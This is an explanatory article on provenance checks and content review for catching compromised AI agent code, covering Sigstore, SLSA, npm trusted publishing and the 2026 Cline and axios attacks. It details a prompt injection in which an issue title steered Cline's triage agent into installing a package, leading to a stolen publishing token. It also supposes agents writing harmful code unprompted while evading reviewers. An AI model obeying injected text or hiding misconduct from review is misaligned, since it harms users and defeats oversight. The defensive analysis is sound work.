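# Provenance Checks and Content Review for Catching Compromised AI Agent Code

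## Two ways to check a change: its content and its provenance

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through code that they chose to install. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, which developers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. An attacker who gets a harmful release of a popular package published can reach everyone who installs or updates it. AI agents are programs in which a language model edits files, runs commands and submits changes on a user's behalf. They now write some of the code in these packages, and some agents hold the credentials to merge or publish it.

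Defenders can catch a harmful change by reviewing its content or checking its provenance. In content review, a person, scanner or AI model judges the change by what it contains or does. A provenance check examines the record of where, how and from what source the software was produced, without reading the code. A provenance anomaly is a difference between a change's provenance and what earlier changes or a stated policy would lead one to expect. For example, if a project has published every earlier release from one automated workflow, a new release from anywhere else is an anomaly. An anomaly is a reason to hold a release before anyone knows what the code does, but it doesn't prove an attack, because honest maintainers also change their habits.

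Compromised agent output is an AI agent's code or release that is harmful because someone replaced it, used the agent's credentials, or hijacked the agent, or because the agent itself acted badly. How well each check catches such output depends on what is available to examine, which changes as the code moves from its author to its users.

### From commit to install

Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug in undici, an HTTP client that the Node.js project publishes on npm. The agent saves its work as a commit, which records a snapshot of the repository's files, an author, a time and a link to the previous commit. It then proposes adding the commit to `main`, the project's main development branch. A reviewer reads the diff, which lists the added and removed lines, and a maintainer merges the change.

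Reviewers can see a change's content most clearly at this stage, because the change is small and still in the form its author wrote. Provenance is also useful here, because the hosting service can record which account proposed the change, who approved it and whether anyone bypassed the rules. Version 1.2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting the software supply chain, gives a real attack as an example for most stages. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected funds to themselves, which a second reader could have caught. At PHP, an attacker broke into the project's own git server and inserted two malicious commits.

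Users install a built package, though, rather than the commit itself. A build platform, such as GitHub Actions, fetches the source, installs the tools and dependencies that the build needs, and packs the result into an archive. That archive can contain code that is in no commit. The SolarWinds attackers put an implant on the company's build platform that added malicious behavior during each build, and a perfect review of the source would have missed it. SLSA's case for provenance starts from the fact that, without a trustworthy link between source and package, nobody knows "whether the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned". Besides exposing impostors, provenance therefore lets users apply the result of a source review to the package they install.

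The build platform or the workflow signs a statement about the archive, and the workflow uploads the archive and statement to the registry, which can check provenance and content again. The registry can refuse an upload whose provenance does not match the values it expects for that package name. SLSA recommends checking provenance there whenever possible, because one check then protects every user. The registry can also scan the contents. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes how npm, which GitHub runs, scans each new package before anyone can install it, then publishes it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The delay is usually about five minutes, and 15 minutes or more at peak times.

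The package manager on the user's machine can repeat either check before it installs anything. Only a check outside the registry protects against a break-in at the registry. SLSA also allows for monitors, services that keep verifying published packages, but notes that their findings are of little use unless someone acts on them. No provenance check helps a user who types the wrong package name, because an attacker can publish a lookalike package with valid provenance from their own repository.

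### What a signature proves, and how Sigstore makes one

Provenance is useful only if an attacker cannot forge it, and cryptographic signatures provide that protection. The signer runs the file through a hash function to get a short digest, which changes if even one byte of the file changes. The signer then uses a secret private key to produce a signature from the digest. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the digest, but not to produce a new signature. A valid signature thus proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless.

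A traditional signature also doesn't show who holds the key. Sigstore's *Overview* lists this among the weaknesses of traditional signing, along with the work of keeping a private key safe for years and replacing it if it is stolen. Sigstore, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, avoids using a long-lived key. For a release from GitHub Actions, the process works as follows.

1. The workflow requests an identity token from GitHub. The token is a signed statement in a format called OpenID Connect (OIDC) and contains the repository, the workflow file, the commit and the branch or tag of this run. GitHub issues it only if the workflow has permission to request one.
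2. A Sigstore client inside the build creates a fresh key pair. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with a signature over the token's subject field that proves possession of the private key.
3. Fulcio downloads GitHub's published keys, verifies the token and the proof of possession, and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. It also enters the certificate in a public certificate log, as Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
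4. The client signs the artifact or the statement about it and discards the private key.
5. The client sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a separate public log to which Sigstore can add entries but from which it cannot quietly delete them.
6. A user's software later verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, traces the certificate to Sigstore's root, confirms the entry in Rekor and compares the identity in the certificate with the expected one.

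A ten-minute certificate is still usable a year later because its Rekor entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Security model* notes that Rekor's operator could forge timestamps over short periods, and that long-term trust requires somebody to monitor the log. Step 3 depends on a larger assumption, because Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. There is no longer a signing key on disk for an attacker to steal, but an attacker who can run code inside the right workflow at the right moment can obtain a genuine certificate.

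The workflow usually signs an attestation, which is a statement about a piece of software. The common format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a supply chain. Its *Statement layer specification* gives a statement four main fields: the version of the format, the subject, the predicate type and the predicate. The subject lists one or more artifacts with their digests. Software matches artifacts only by digest, so renaming a file doesn't affect the match. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate holds the claim. In a provenance attestation, the predicate includes the build platform's identity, the type of build and the user-supplied inputs, such as the source repository. Other predicates can hold the results of a vulnerability scan or the facts of a code review, so evidence of a content review can also be signed.

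### One signing identity, field by field

The identity in step 6 is a line of text in the certificate. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of publication records in five registries, gives undici's identity as an example. It is GitHub's address followed by `nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `nodejs` | The GitHub account that owns the repository |
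| `undici` | The repository that holds the workflow file |
| `.github/workflows/release.yml` | The workflow file, a list of the steps to run |
| `refs/heads/main` | The Git ref, here the branch `main`; for a tag it would begin with `refs/tags/` |

Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* shows that Fulcio copies the signing identity from a single field of GitHub's token, and that field describes the workflow file. If a project uses a shared workflow from another repository, the signing identity contains that repository's name, and the project's own name appears in a separate field of the certificate. A check that reads only the signing identity would then confirm which workflow signed the release but not whose code it built. This is rare, as Santos-Grueiro found that the two fields differed in 41 releases of one package, out of 145 packages sampled.

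The ref causes problems more often. When a project starts its release workflow from a tag, its signing identity changes with each version, because the tag usually contains the version number. A rule that requires an exact match would therefore raise an alarm at every release. Ignoring the ref prevents these alarms, but also lets through a release that someone ran from a stray branch of the right repository.

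The signing identity does not include the code's author or any other person. Other fields in the certificate can record the commit, the event that started the run and a link to the run, according to the copy of Fulcio's field list (*oid-info.md*) in the source archive of Debian, a Linux distribution. If an agent writes a change and a maintainer merges it, undici's release workflow signs it the same way it would sign the maintainer's own work.

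### Trusted publishing

A registry can use the same kind of identity token to decide who may upload. In trusted publishing, a registered automated workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token instead of a stored password or token. On npm, a maintainer registers the repository, its owner and the workflow's filename. When that workflow publishes a public package from a public repository, npm generates provenance automatically.

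According to npm's documentation, the registry still accepts stored tokens and manual uploads alongside trusted publishing, and a publisher can turn provenance off. A maintainer can disallow tokens in the package's settings, but manual uploads with a second factor remain possible. A package can also have provenance without trusted publishing. In one version of undici's release workflow, Node.js published the package's type definitions with the provenance option but still logged in with a stored npm token. Someone who stole that token could have published from any computer, though without the provenance of Node.js's workflow.

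Registered names also have a weakness, because someone else can claim a repository name after its owner abandons it. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reported in October 2026 that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could publish to more than 1,500 packages still bound to that name. GitHub responded by making unvalidated bindings expire after 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Fulcio's certificates can include permanent identifiers for the repository and its owner, which do not pass to the next person who claims the name, but a verifier that compares only readable names loses this protection.

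GitHub also offers staged publishing, an optional feature from May 2026 that holds a new version until someone approves it with a second factor. According to GitHub, publishing credentials alone are then no longer enough to release a version. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that the approval button stays disabled until the malware scan has finished. The same update lets one package register several workflows, any one of which can authorize an upload. Maintainers therefore don't need to keep a stored token for special cases, but the package is only as well protected as its least restrictive workflow.

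All of this requires a package to have provenance, and many do not. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had an attestation of this kind on at least one release. The samples include only packages that release regularly, so the shares across the full registries may well be lower. On Maven Central, the main registry for Java, nearly every package had a traditional signing key, but the records contained no build workflow to compare.

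### SLSA's levels

Two packages can both have provenance and deserve very different amounts of trust in it. SLSA grades the difference in its Build Track.

Build Level 1 requires provenance, but it may be unsigned. SLSA calls it trivial to forge, though it catches mistakes such as releasing from a commit that never reached the official repository. Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance itself. If someone alters the package after the build, it no longer matches its provenance, though a determined attacker may still find it easy to forge the provenance. Build Level 3 also isolates builds so that one cannot influence another, even within the same project, and keeps the signing secret out of reach of the build steps that the project defines. Forging provenance then requires exploiting a vulnerability in the platform, which most attackers cannot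 do.

At Level 2, a user trusts every developer who can influence the project's build, while at Level 3 the user trusts the platform. SLSA places npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, although several reports on the TanStack attack of May 2026 described the malicious packages as carrying valid Level 3 attestations. Even Level 3 provides assurance only that the platform faithfully built the package from its source, so a package built from malicious source can still meet Level 3.

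The Source Track, which SLSA (2025) added in version 1.2 in November 2025, covers the stages before the build. Source Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires a continuous history that nobody can rewrite, with attestations of who made each change and when. Level 3 requires the hosting service to continuously enforce the organization's own rules, such as mandatory tests, and to record that it did so. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. If someone alters the change during review, the reviewers must approve the final version too.

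SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so the review a change needs depends on whether a developer or an AI agent submits it. When a developer writes a change, the developer and one reviewer satisfy Level 4. When an agent submits a change under its own account, two people must review it, and approval from a second AI model does not count. But if a developer submits the agent's work under their own name, it needs only one reviewer, and the record looks the same as if the developer had typed every line.

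The specification also lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, so that it can merge changes without two-party review. One of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Nobody may be able to unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. That condition suits a program whose behavior follows from its code, but an agent built on a language model also acts on the text it reads, so an outsider may be able to steer it with a bug report without touching its codebase. An organization could exempt such an agent in good faith and lose most of the protection Level 4 is meant to provide.

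### Where expectations come from

SLSA's levels describe how good the evidence is. Someone still has to know what the evidence should show, and SLSA gives three ways to form that expectation.

Under trust on first use, the verifier accepts the first release it sees and compares each later release with the earlier ones. This needs no cooperation from the project, and it is the only option for a user whose suppliers have declared nothing. However, the check is limited by the package's history. If earlier releases had no provenance, the verifier cannot treat missing provenance in a new release as a warning sign. A legitimate move to a new workflow also looks much like an attack.

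Alternatively, the producer can declare the expected values, as npm's maintainers do when they register a trusted publisher. A declaration distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones, which a comparison with history cannot do. Attackers may target the declaration itself, so SLSA recommends some protection against an adversary acting alone to edit it, such as requiring two parties to approve any change.

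Finally, the source repository can define the expectation. In Go, a package's name is the location of its repository, so an attacker has no separate mapping to redirect. Anyone who controls the repository controls both the code and the expectation.

The guidance on checking build provenance explicitly assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but cannot write to the source repository and has no insider access. Santos-Grueiro similarly excludes attackers who control the project's release workflow. The guidance's assumption is reasonable for an attacker with a stolen publishing token, but it doesn't hold for a coding agent with permission to merge, because writing to the repository is part of the agent's job.

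### Kinds of content review

Content review has to cover this, and each form of it misses different things. The oldest form is reading the change. A reader can check whether the code does what its description says, and whether this project has a reason to open a network connection at that point. But readers get tired, and they see only what the tool displays. SLSA requires hosting services to show readable differences for plain text, but only recommends showing changes to images, compiled files and other binary data in a form that people can understand.

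Static scanning examines code without running it. A scanner searches for known malicious fragments or for suspicious combinations, such as a script that runs at installation, reads stored passwords and contacts an unfamiliar server. Scanning is fast enough for a registry to apply to every upload. Attackers respond by scrambling the code or having it download the harmful part later. Scrambled code has to unscramble itself to act, so testers can observe what it does by running the package on an isolated, disposable machine that records the files it opens and the connections it makes. However, code that waits for a certain date or a particular victim's machine may do nothing during the test.

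Comparing a release with the previous version narrows the search for malicious code. An installation script added in a small bug-fix release stands out even if it looks harmless on its own. Reviewers can also compare the published archive with the commit named in its provenance, which can expose files added during the build. Comparing versions doesn't help much when the previous version was already compromised, or when an update is so large that everything in it is new.

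An AI model can read a diff or a whole package and explain what it appears to do. It can recognize some of the purpose a human reader would see, and it can do this for more code than any human team could read. But it can miss malicious code or flag harmless code, and an attacker can plant text in the code to try to sway its verdict.

Whether code is harmful depends partly on context, which is a difficulty for all of these methods. Code that collects passwords is malware in a date-formatting library but the advertised function of a security-testing tool. When GitHub introduced its scan on npm, it also added a metadata requirement for such dual-use packages.

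### Three routes to a compromised agent output

In replacement, someone substitutes other code for the agent's output or publishes with the agent's credentials. The attacker may upload straight to the registry or push code into the repository and let the official workflow release it, and these two methods leave different records. In hijacking, the agent does the work itself but follows an attacker's instructions, which it may have read in a bug report, a web page or a file. In misconduct, the agent writes something harmful without any attacker's involvement, because its training or task has led it to.

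| Route | What a provenance check should find | What content review should find |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, uploaded directly to the registry | Missing or different provenance, if earlier releases or a policy set an expectation | Conventional malware that stands out against the previous version |
| Replacement, released through the official workflow | The expected repository and workflow; perhaps an odd branch or a missing approval | The same malware, and a chance to stop it before the merge if the rules require review |
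| Hijacked agent | The expected account, repository and workflow; traces of the attacker only in a record of the agent's session, if one exists | Code that does not belong to the assigned task |
| Agent's own misconduct | No anomaly, because every record is true | The only evidence there is, and possibly subtle, since the agent may know how reviewers work |

Provenance checks should become less effective from the top of the table to the bottom, as the harmful act gets closer to the agent's normal work. SLSA does not address producers who intentionally publish malicious software, but it can reduce the risk from insiders at an otherwise trusted organization. An agent whose changes need two human approvals is in the position of an insider, while one that may merge and publish alone is effectively the producer.

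The routes can also combine. A hijacked agent may leak a publishing token, which the attacker then uses to upload directly, without the agent. The anomaly predicted in the first row would then appear at the registry, even though the attack began with a hijacking.

Attacks on ordinary projects can test most of these predictions, because a registry's records look the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If a release uploaded directly with a stolen token still carried the project's usual provenance, that would contradict the first row. If an attack through the official workflow left a clear anomaly, the second row would be too pessimistic. The last row is the hardest to test. Its closest human counterpart is a maintainer who earns a project's trust over years and then abuses it.

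## Cline and axios, 2026: releases without their usual attestation

When an attacker uploads a package straight to the registry, the release should lack the project's usual provenance. This happened in two attacks on npm in early 2026, and anyone could see the missing provenance in npm's public records. The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, probably began when someone hijacked an AI agent. Axios, a much more popular package, was attacked through a person who had been compromised.

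### From an issue title to a publishing token

Developers use Cline as an editor extension or from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent to sort and answer new GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent ran Anthropic's Claude inside a GitHub Actions workflow and could execute shell commands. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue.

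The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions, which made it vulnerable to prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker places commands in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if its operator had written them. Security researcher Adnan Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package. The agent installed the package in every attempt. The package's install script ran immediately, so the model could not inspect the code first.

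The agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code and had no publishing token. However, the workflows in a GitHub repository can share a cache, which stores files so that later runs don't have to download them again. Code running in the agent's workflow could plant altered files in that cache. Cline's nightly release workflow would then load those files while it had access to the publishing tokens. The npm token in that workflow could also publish stable releases, because npm ties such a token to a package and Cline published its nightly and stable versions under the same package name.

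An outsider could therefore use an issue title to obtain a publishing token without the agent handling the token. Reviewing the agent's code would not have caught this, because the agent didn't need to propose any change to Cline.

The attacker likely took this route, but this is not proven. Khan found that nightly runs between January 31 and February 3 had failed with signs of a poisoned cache, and considered the issue agent the most obvious entry point. Cline describes the vulnerability and the exposed token, but does not say who took the token or when.

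Khan had reported the vulnerability on January 1 and followed up three times without a useful reply. After Khan published it on February 9, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. npm's management page for the organization showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan that they had working npm credentials for Cline. Khan passed on the warning, and Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked every token.

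### What was in cline 2.3.0

At 11:26 UTC on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish cline 2.3.0. Cline later compared it with version 2.2.3 and found that the program file was byte-for-byte identical. The only changed file was `package.json`, which lists a package's version, dependencies and scripts. It had a new version number and a one-line install script that put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine.

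Sources disagree on how dangerous the attack was. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for the security company StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) treats OpenClaw as a high-value implant because it can run commands and has broad access to the user's files. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, written for Endor Labs, Plate (2026) considers the attack closer to a prank because the release did not start OpenClaw's background service. The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates its severity as low.

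The Cline release was hard to classify by content alone, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and some tools do install other tools. The release was harmful because nobody at Cline had decided to install OpenClaw on users' machines, and the code doesn't show that. A reviewer could still find the install script suspicious, since the previous version had no such script and nothing in Cline needed OpenClaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes an AI scanner that flagged the release for installing a global package without the user's consent.

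The publication record was also suspicious. npm listed the publisher as `clinebotorg`, an account belonging to Cline, and showed no attestation. StepSecurity and Endor Labs both noticed the missing provenance, the change of publisher, and the install script.

Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23 UTC and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. By then users had downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times. Deprecation adds a warning but does not delete anything, and Plate notes that the archive was still available afterwards.

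### How Cline audited its other releases

The attacker might have published other releases that nobody had noticed. Cline had already given one all-clear on February 11, partly on the grounds that authorized Cline accounts had published every npm version. But a release published with a stolen token appears under the account that owns the token, so version 2.3.0 would have passed that check.

After the attack, Cline audited everything it had released since installing the issue agent in December. It matched each version of its editor extensions to a tag in the repository and to a run of the release workflow. For npm, it downloaded every archive and compared the files with the source code at the corresponding commit. It also traced each commit on the main branch to a team member or a reviewed outside contribution. It found no other unauthorized releases or commits.

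Matching releases to tags and workflow runs exposes an upload that bypassed the workflow, as 2.3.0 did, but not code that an attacker added during a genuine run, which a poisoned cache makes possible. The file comparison can expose such code, but Cline reports doing it only for the npm package. There is no sign that anyone altered an extension this way, though matching tags and runs would not have revealed it.

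### Did earlier stable releases have attestations?

Likhith states that every earlier legitimate release of cline used trusted publishing. If so, version 2.3.0 was a clear evidence downgrade. But the registry records published by the two security companies support only a weaker claim.

Plate shows the record for 2.3.0 beside the record for a nightly version, `2.2.3-nightly.1771330659`, which has both an attestation and a trusted publisher. The last part of that version number appears to be a Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970) for 12:17 UTC on February 17, about 51 minutes *after* the malicious release. Likhith reproduces one trusted-publisher record but doesn't say which version it belongs to. Neither article shows an attestation on a stable release from before the attack.

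Cline's statements suggest that there may have been no earlier release with provenance. Its postmortem says that versions from 2.4.0 onward "now include" attestations, and lists the exclusive use of trusted publishing among the changes it made in response. On February 11 it told Khan that its organization's accounts had published all the npm versions, whereas npm lists "GitHub Actions" as the publisher when a release comes through trusted publishing. But StepSecurity flagged 2.3.0 before the nightly version that Plate shows, and gives missing provenance as one of its reasons. That would make sense only if some earlier release had provenance, unless StepSecurity worked out this reason later.

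Cline most likely introduced trusted publishing for nightly versions first and still published stable ones with a token, but the published records are inconclusive.

The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Whether this rule would have stopped Cline 2.3.0 depends on which earlier versions had attestations. Santos-Grueiro notes that since pnpm 10.24.0, the rule ignores prereleases, such as nightly versions, when it checks a stable version. If only Cline's nightly versions had attestations, the rule would have accepted 2.3.0 without a warning.

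### The takeover of axios

axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, wrote a postmortem of the attack, from which Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, quotes long passages.

About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. A message during the meeting said something on Saayman's computer was out of date. The update Saayman installed was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The attacker used it to obtain Saayman's npm credentials. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated North Korean group.

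On March 31, the attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4, for users of the older 0.x line, at 01:00. Kurmi (2026), in *axios Compromised on npm*, compared 1.14.1 with 1.14.0 and found that only one of the 86 files, `package.json`, had changed. The changed file added a dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, whose name resembles the legitimate library `crypto-js`. No code in axios used it. Anyone who installed a compromised release of axios also installed this package, and its install script downloaded a trojan for the user's operating system. The script then deleted itself and left a clean `package.json`, so a developer who inspected the installed files later would see nothing wrong.

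The attacker had also published a harmless version of `plain-crypto-js` about 18 hours earlier, so that the package would have some history. Content review of axios's own code would have found nothing, as with Cline. To catch the attack, a reviewer would have had to ask why a library for web requests had added a cryptography package it never used, or read that package's install script.

The registry's records were easier to interpret, at least for 1.14.1. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares them with the records for the previous version:

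| npm's record | axios 1.14.0 | axios 1.14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub Actions | Saayman's account |
| Trusted publisher | Yes | None |
| Saayman's e-mail address | The usual Gmail address | A new Proton Mail address |

Kurmi also found that the repository had no commit or tag for 1.14.1. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) suggested in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that a package version with no matching GitHub release is a useful warning sign.

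Version 0.30.4 was harder to distinguish from an honest release. Saayman said during the response that the 1.x line used trusted publishing but the 0.x line still relied on a long-lived token. The maintainers' own 0.30.3 came from the same account and also lacked provenance, so a user who compared 0.30.4 only with 0.30.3 would not have found the missing attestation unusual. An automatic rule that compares attestations across releases would flag 0.30.4 only if it also considered the 1.x releases. The changed e-mail address and the new dependency were still clues.

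### Conflicting accounts of how axios published

Reports disagree on whether axios used trusted publishing. Willison wrote that the attack appeared to come from a leaked long-lived token and that axios had an open request to adopt trusted publishing. Huntress, a security company, reported that axios's workflow supplied a stored token alongside its trusted-publishing identity, and that npm used the token for every release. A copy of axios's changelog on unpkg lists a switch to trusted publishing that came after the attack.

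The registry record for 1.14.0 is better evidence than any of these of how that release was made, because npm itself recorded a trusted publisher for it. The record contradicts Huntress's claim that every release used the token, but it does not prove Kurmi's broader claim that every legitimate 1.x release used trusted publishing. The later changelog entry might refer to a cleanup of the workflow, but that is a guess. The 0.x line did change after the attack, since NewReleases' *npm axios 0.31.0* lists trusted publishing among that version's improvements.

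Saayman's postmortem should take precedence over the early reports of a leaked token in explaining how the attacker got in. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer can use whatever credentials are on it, and two-factor authentication did not protect the account. It is unclear whether the attacker uploaded the releases with a stored token, as Kurmi inferred, or from a logged-in session, as Datadog wrote.

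The blog Adventures in Nodeland is more pessimistic. It argues that with trusted publishing, the malicious release would have carried a valid signature in the real maintainer's name. This did not happen with 1.14.1, which had no provenance because the attacker bypassed the workflow. But the objection has some force, because the attacker also had access to Saayman's GitHub account, which had more permissions than at least one other maintainer's. They could perhaps have changed the source code and released it through the official workflow. A more patient attacker might therefore have published a malicious release with the usual attestation.

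### Who noticed, and by what signal

The malicious axios releases spread quickly. Huntress recorded the first infection 89 seconds after 1.14.1 appeared, and at least 135 of the computers it monitors contacted the attacker's server. Sophos' *axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* reports the first activity among its customers at about 00:45 UTC and widespread effects by 01:00. eSentire's *examining the blast radius from the axios npm supply chain compromise* counts 19 affected customers. Each company could see only its own customers, so the total must be higher, but nobody has measured it. Not every infection gave the attacker control. Datadog Security Labs found mistakes in the malware that stopped the Windows version from starting fully and crashed the Linux version inside containers, the isolated environments where many builds run.

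The table shows when people and scanners noticed the two attacks. Times for axios are relative to the release of 1.14.1.

| Release | Time after publication | Who | Signal or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| cline 2.3.0 | 14 minutes | StepSecurity | Changed publisher, missing provenance and new install script |
| cline 2.3.0 | 7 hours 57 minutes | Cline | Published a clean version, then deprecated the bad one |
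| axios | 16 minutes *before* | Socket, a security company | Automated scan flagged the added dependency as malware |
| axios | 1 hour 16 minutes | DigitalBrainJS, another axios maintainer | Proposed deprecating the bad versions and contacted npm |
| axios | 1 hour 27 minutes | Huntress | Disguised program on several customers' computers |
| axios | 1 hour 28 minutes | Elastic, a software company | Reported the attack to axios after an AI model flagged the changes in 0.30.4 |
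| axios | 1 hour 57 minutes | StepSecurity | Opened a public warning, which the attacker deleted |
| axios | 2 hours 53 minutes | npm | Removed both versions |

Socket's scanner was the fastest, flagging `plain-crypto-js` about six minutes after the harmful version appeared and before any axios release depended on it. The attack would have failed if npm had acted on that alert at once, but the alert was about an obscure new package that nothing yet connected to axios.

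The alert at Elastic came from a tool that Joe Desimone had built the previous Friday and was running on a laptop. According to *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026), the tool monitored the 15,000 most downloaded packages, compared each new release with the one before it, and used an AI model to check whether the changes were malicious. This check did not depend on who had published axios. When the tool flagged axios 0.30.4, Desimone tried to tell npm, but the e-mail bounced and the reporting page returned an error, so he asked for help on X. Elastic formally reported the compromise to the axios project at 01:50 UTC, according to *Elastic releases detections for the Axios supply chain compromise* (Elastic Security Labs, 2026).

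Meanwhile, the attacker was using Saayman's GitHub account to delete warnings. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity opened issues at 02:19 and 02:32, and both were deleted. A third, opened at 03:00, stayed up. The stolen account had higher permissions than DigitalBrainJS, who therefore could not remove the attacker's access and had to ask npm to intervene. npm removed the releases at about 03:15. By then, 1.14.1 had been online for 2 hours and 53 minutes and 0.30.4 for 2 hours and 15 minutes.

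No account of the axios attack describes the missing attestation as the first warning sign. Kurmi credits StepSecurity's detection to an AI analysis of the package and to a monitor that detected unusual network connections during builds, then cites the publication record as forensic evidence. The reasons for the first known alert in the Cline case included both the missing provenance and the install script, so it is impossible to tell whether the missing provenance would have been enough by itself.

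A faster alert also did not lead to a faster response. StepSecurity flagged cline 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, yet Cline took almost eight hours to replace it. The hour may explain part of the delay, since the attack began at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, the time zone Cline uses in its postmortem.

### Why the missing attestation stopped nobody

npm accepted all three malicious releases. It had no rule to reject a version without provenance from a project that normally supplies it, as VentureBeat (2026) pointed out after the axios attack. Nor could projects impose one by allowing only trusted publishing, an option that crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, does offer, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*.

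Cline could at least have disallowed tokens in its package settings, but Plate concludes from the metadata that it had not. The setting would have blocked the upload of 2.3.0, since the attacker apparently had only a token. It would have protected axios less, because that attacker controlled the lead maintainer's computer and account and might have been able to change the setting or approve a manual upload.

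Users did not have to check anything either, since an ordinary `npm install` fetched the new version and ran its install scripts with or without an attestation. Axios' *Security policy* now states that every axios release on npm has an attestation, and tells users to treat a missing one on a recent version as a potential supply-chain incident. This is more useful than a pattern in past releases, because users no longer have to guess whether the project stopped attesting releases on purpose.

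Users still have to check for attestations, however. The policy recommends `npm audit signatures`, which checks the attestations of a project's packages. According to Kurmi, the malware in axios 1.14.1 contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of installation, so a user who installed it in the normal way and only then ran the command would have been too late. The policy also recommends turning off install scripts, which would have stopped the harmful step in both attacks without checking provenance.

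Developers can realistically check by hand only the few packages they choose directly. A typical project also installs hundreds or thousands of packages that those depend on, and many victims of the axios compromise had never chosen axios themselves. Plate therefore argues that package managers need to make the comparison automatically and refuse a version whose attestations have disappeared.

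## pnpm's no-downgrade rule: what it catches and what it blocks

pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, can already do this with its optional rule against evidence downgrades, releases with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.21*, introduced the rule in November 2025 as a way to avoid "potentially compromised versions".

The rule would have refused both malicious axios releases, but also version 0.30.3, which axios's real maintainers published. Santos-Grueiro measured how often each kind of refusal happens, which depends largely on how projects publish fixes for older versions.

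### The rule as an algorithm

When a user adds or updates a package, pnpm picks a version that fits the request. With the setting `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, pnpm 10 then takes these steps:

1. It ranks the evidence of the chosen version: 2 for a trusted publisher, 1 for provenance alone, 0 for neither.
2. It lists every version of the package with an earlier publication date. If the chosen version is a stable release, pnpm leaves prereleases off the list.
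3. It finds the highest rank on the list.
4. If the chosen version ranks lower than that, pnpm stops the whole install with an error.

In symbols, pnpm refuses a version *v* if rank(*v*) < max rank(*u*), where *u* runs over the versions published before *v*.

The rule does not check the code, the publishing account or the repository that the provenance names. A package that has never had any evidence always passes, because its rank is already 0, the lowest possible. The required rank can rise but never fall, so one release from a trusted publisher commits the project to trusted publishing for every later release.

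The order in step 2 matters most in practice. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, the check relies "solely on publish date, not semver" (the version-numbering convention). Many projects maintain several version lines at once, such as 6.x and 7.x, and pnpm compares a new 6.x release with everything published earlier on either line. A user asked pnpm to compare only within a major version. A pnpm maintainer replied that a stolen token can publish on any line, so only the date orders releases reliably. The axios attacker later published on two lines.

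### Why it refuses a security fix

semver is also the name of a small library that compares version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let an attacker stall a program with a specially written version string. They released the fix as 7.5.2, with provenance. In July a maintainer published the same fix for the older 6.x line as version 6.3.1. A fix like this, for an older line after newer lines exist, is called a backport. The maintainer published it by hand and without provenance.

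When a user requests semver 6.3.1, pnpm gives it rank 0. Version 7.5.2, which was published earlier, has rank 1, so pnpm refuses the 6.3.1 security fix as a "possible package takeover". semver has published no 6.x release since, so any package that needs the newest 6.x version triggers the same refusal. Releasing a 6.3.2 with only provenance wouldn't solve this, because semver has since used a trusted publisher and a new release would need rank 2.

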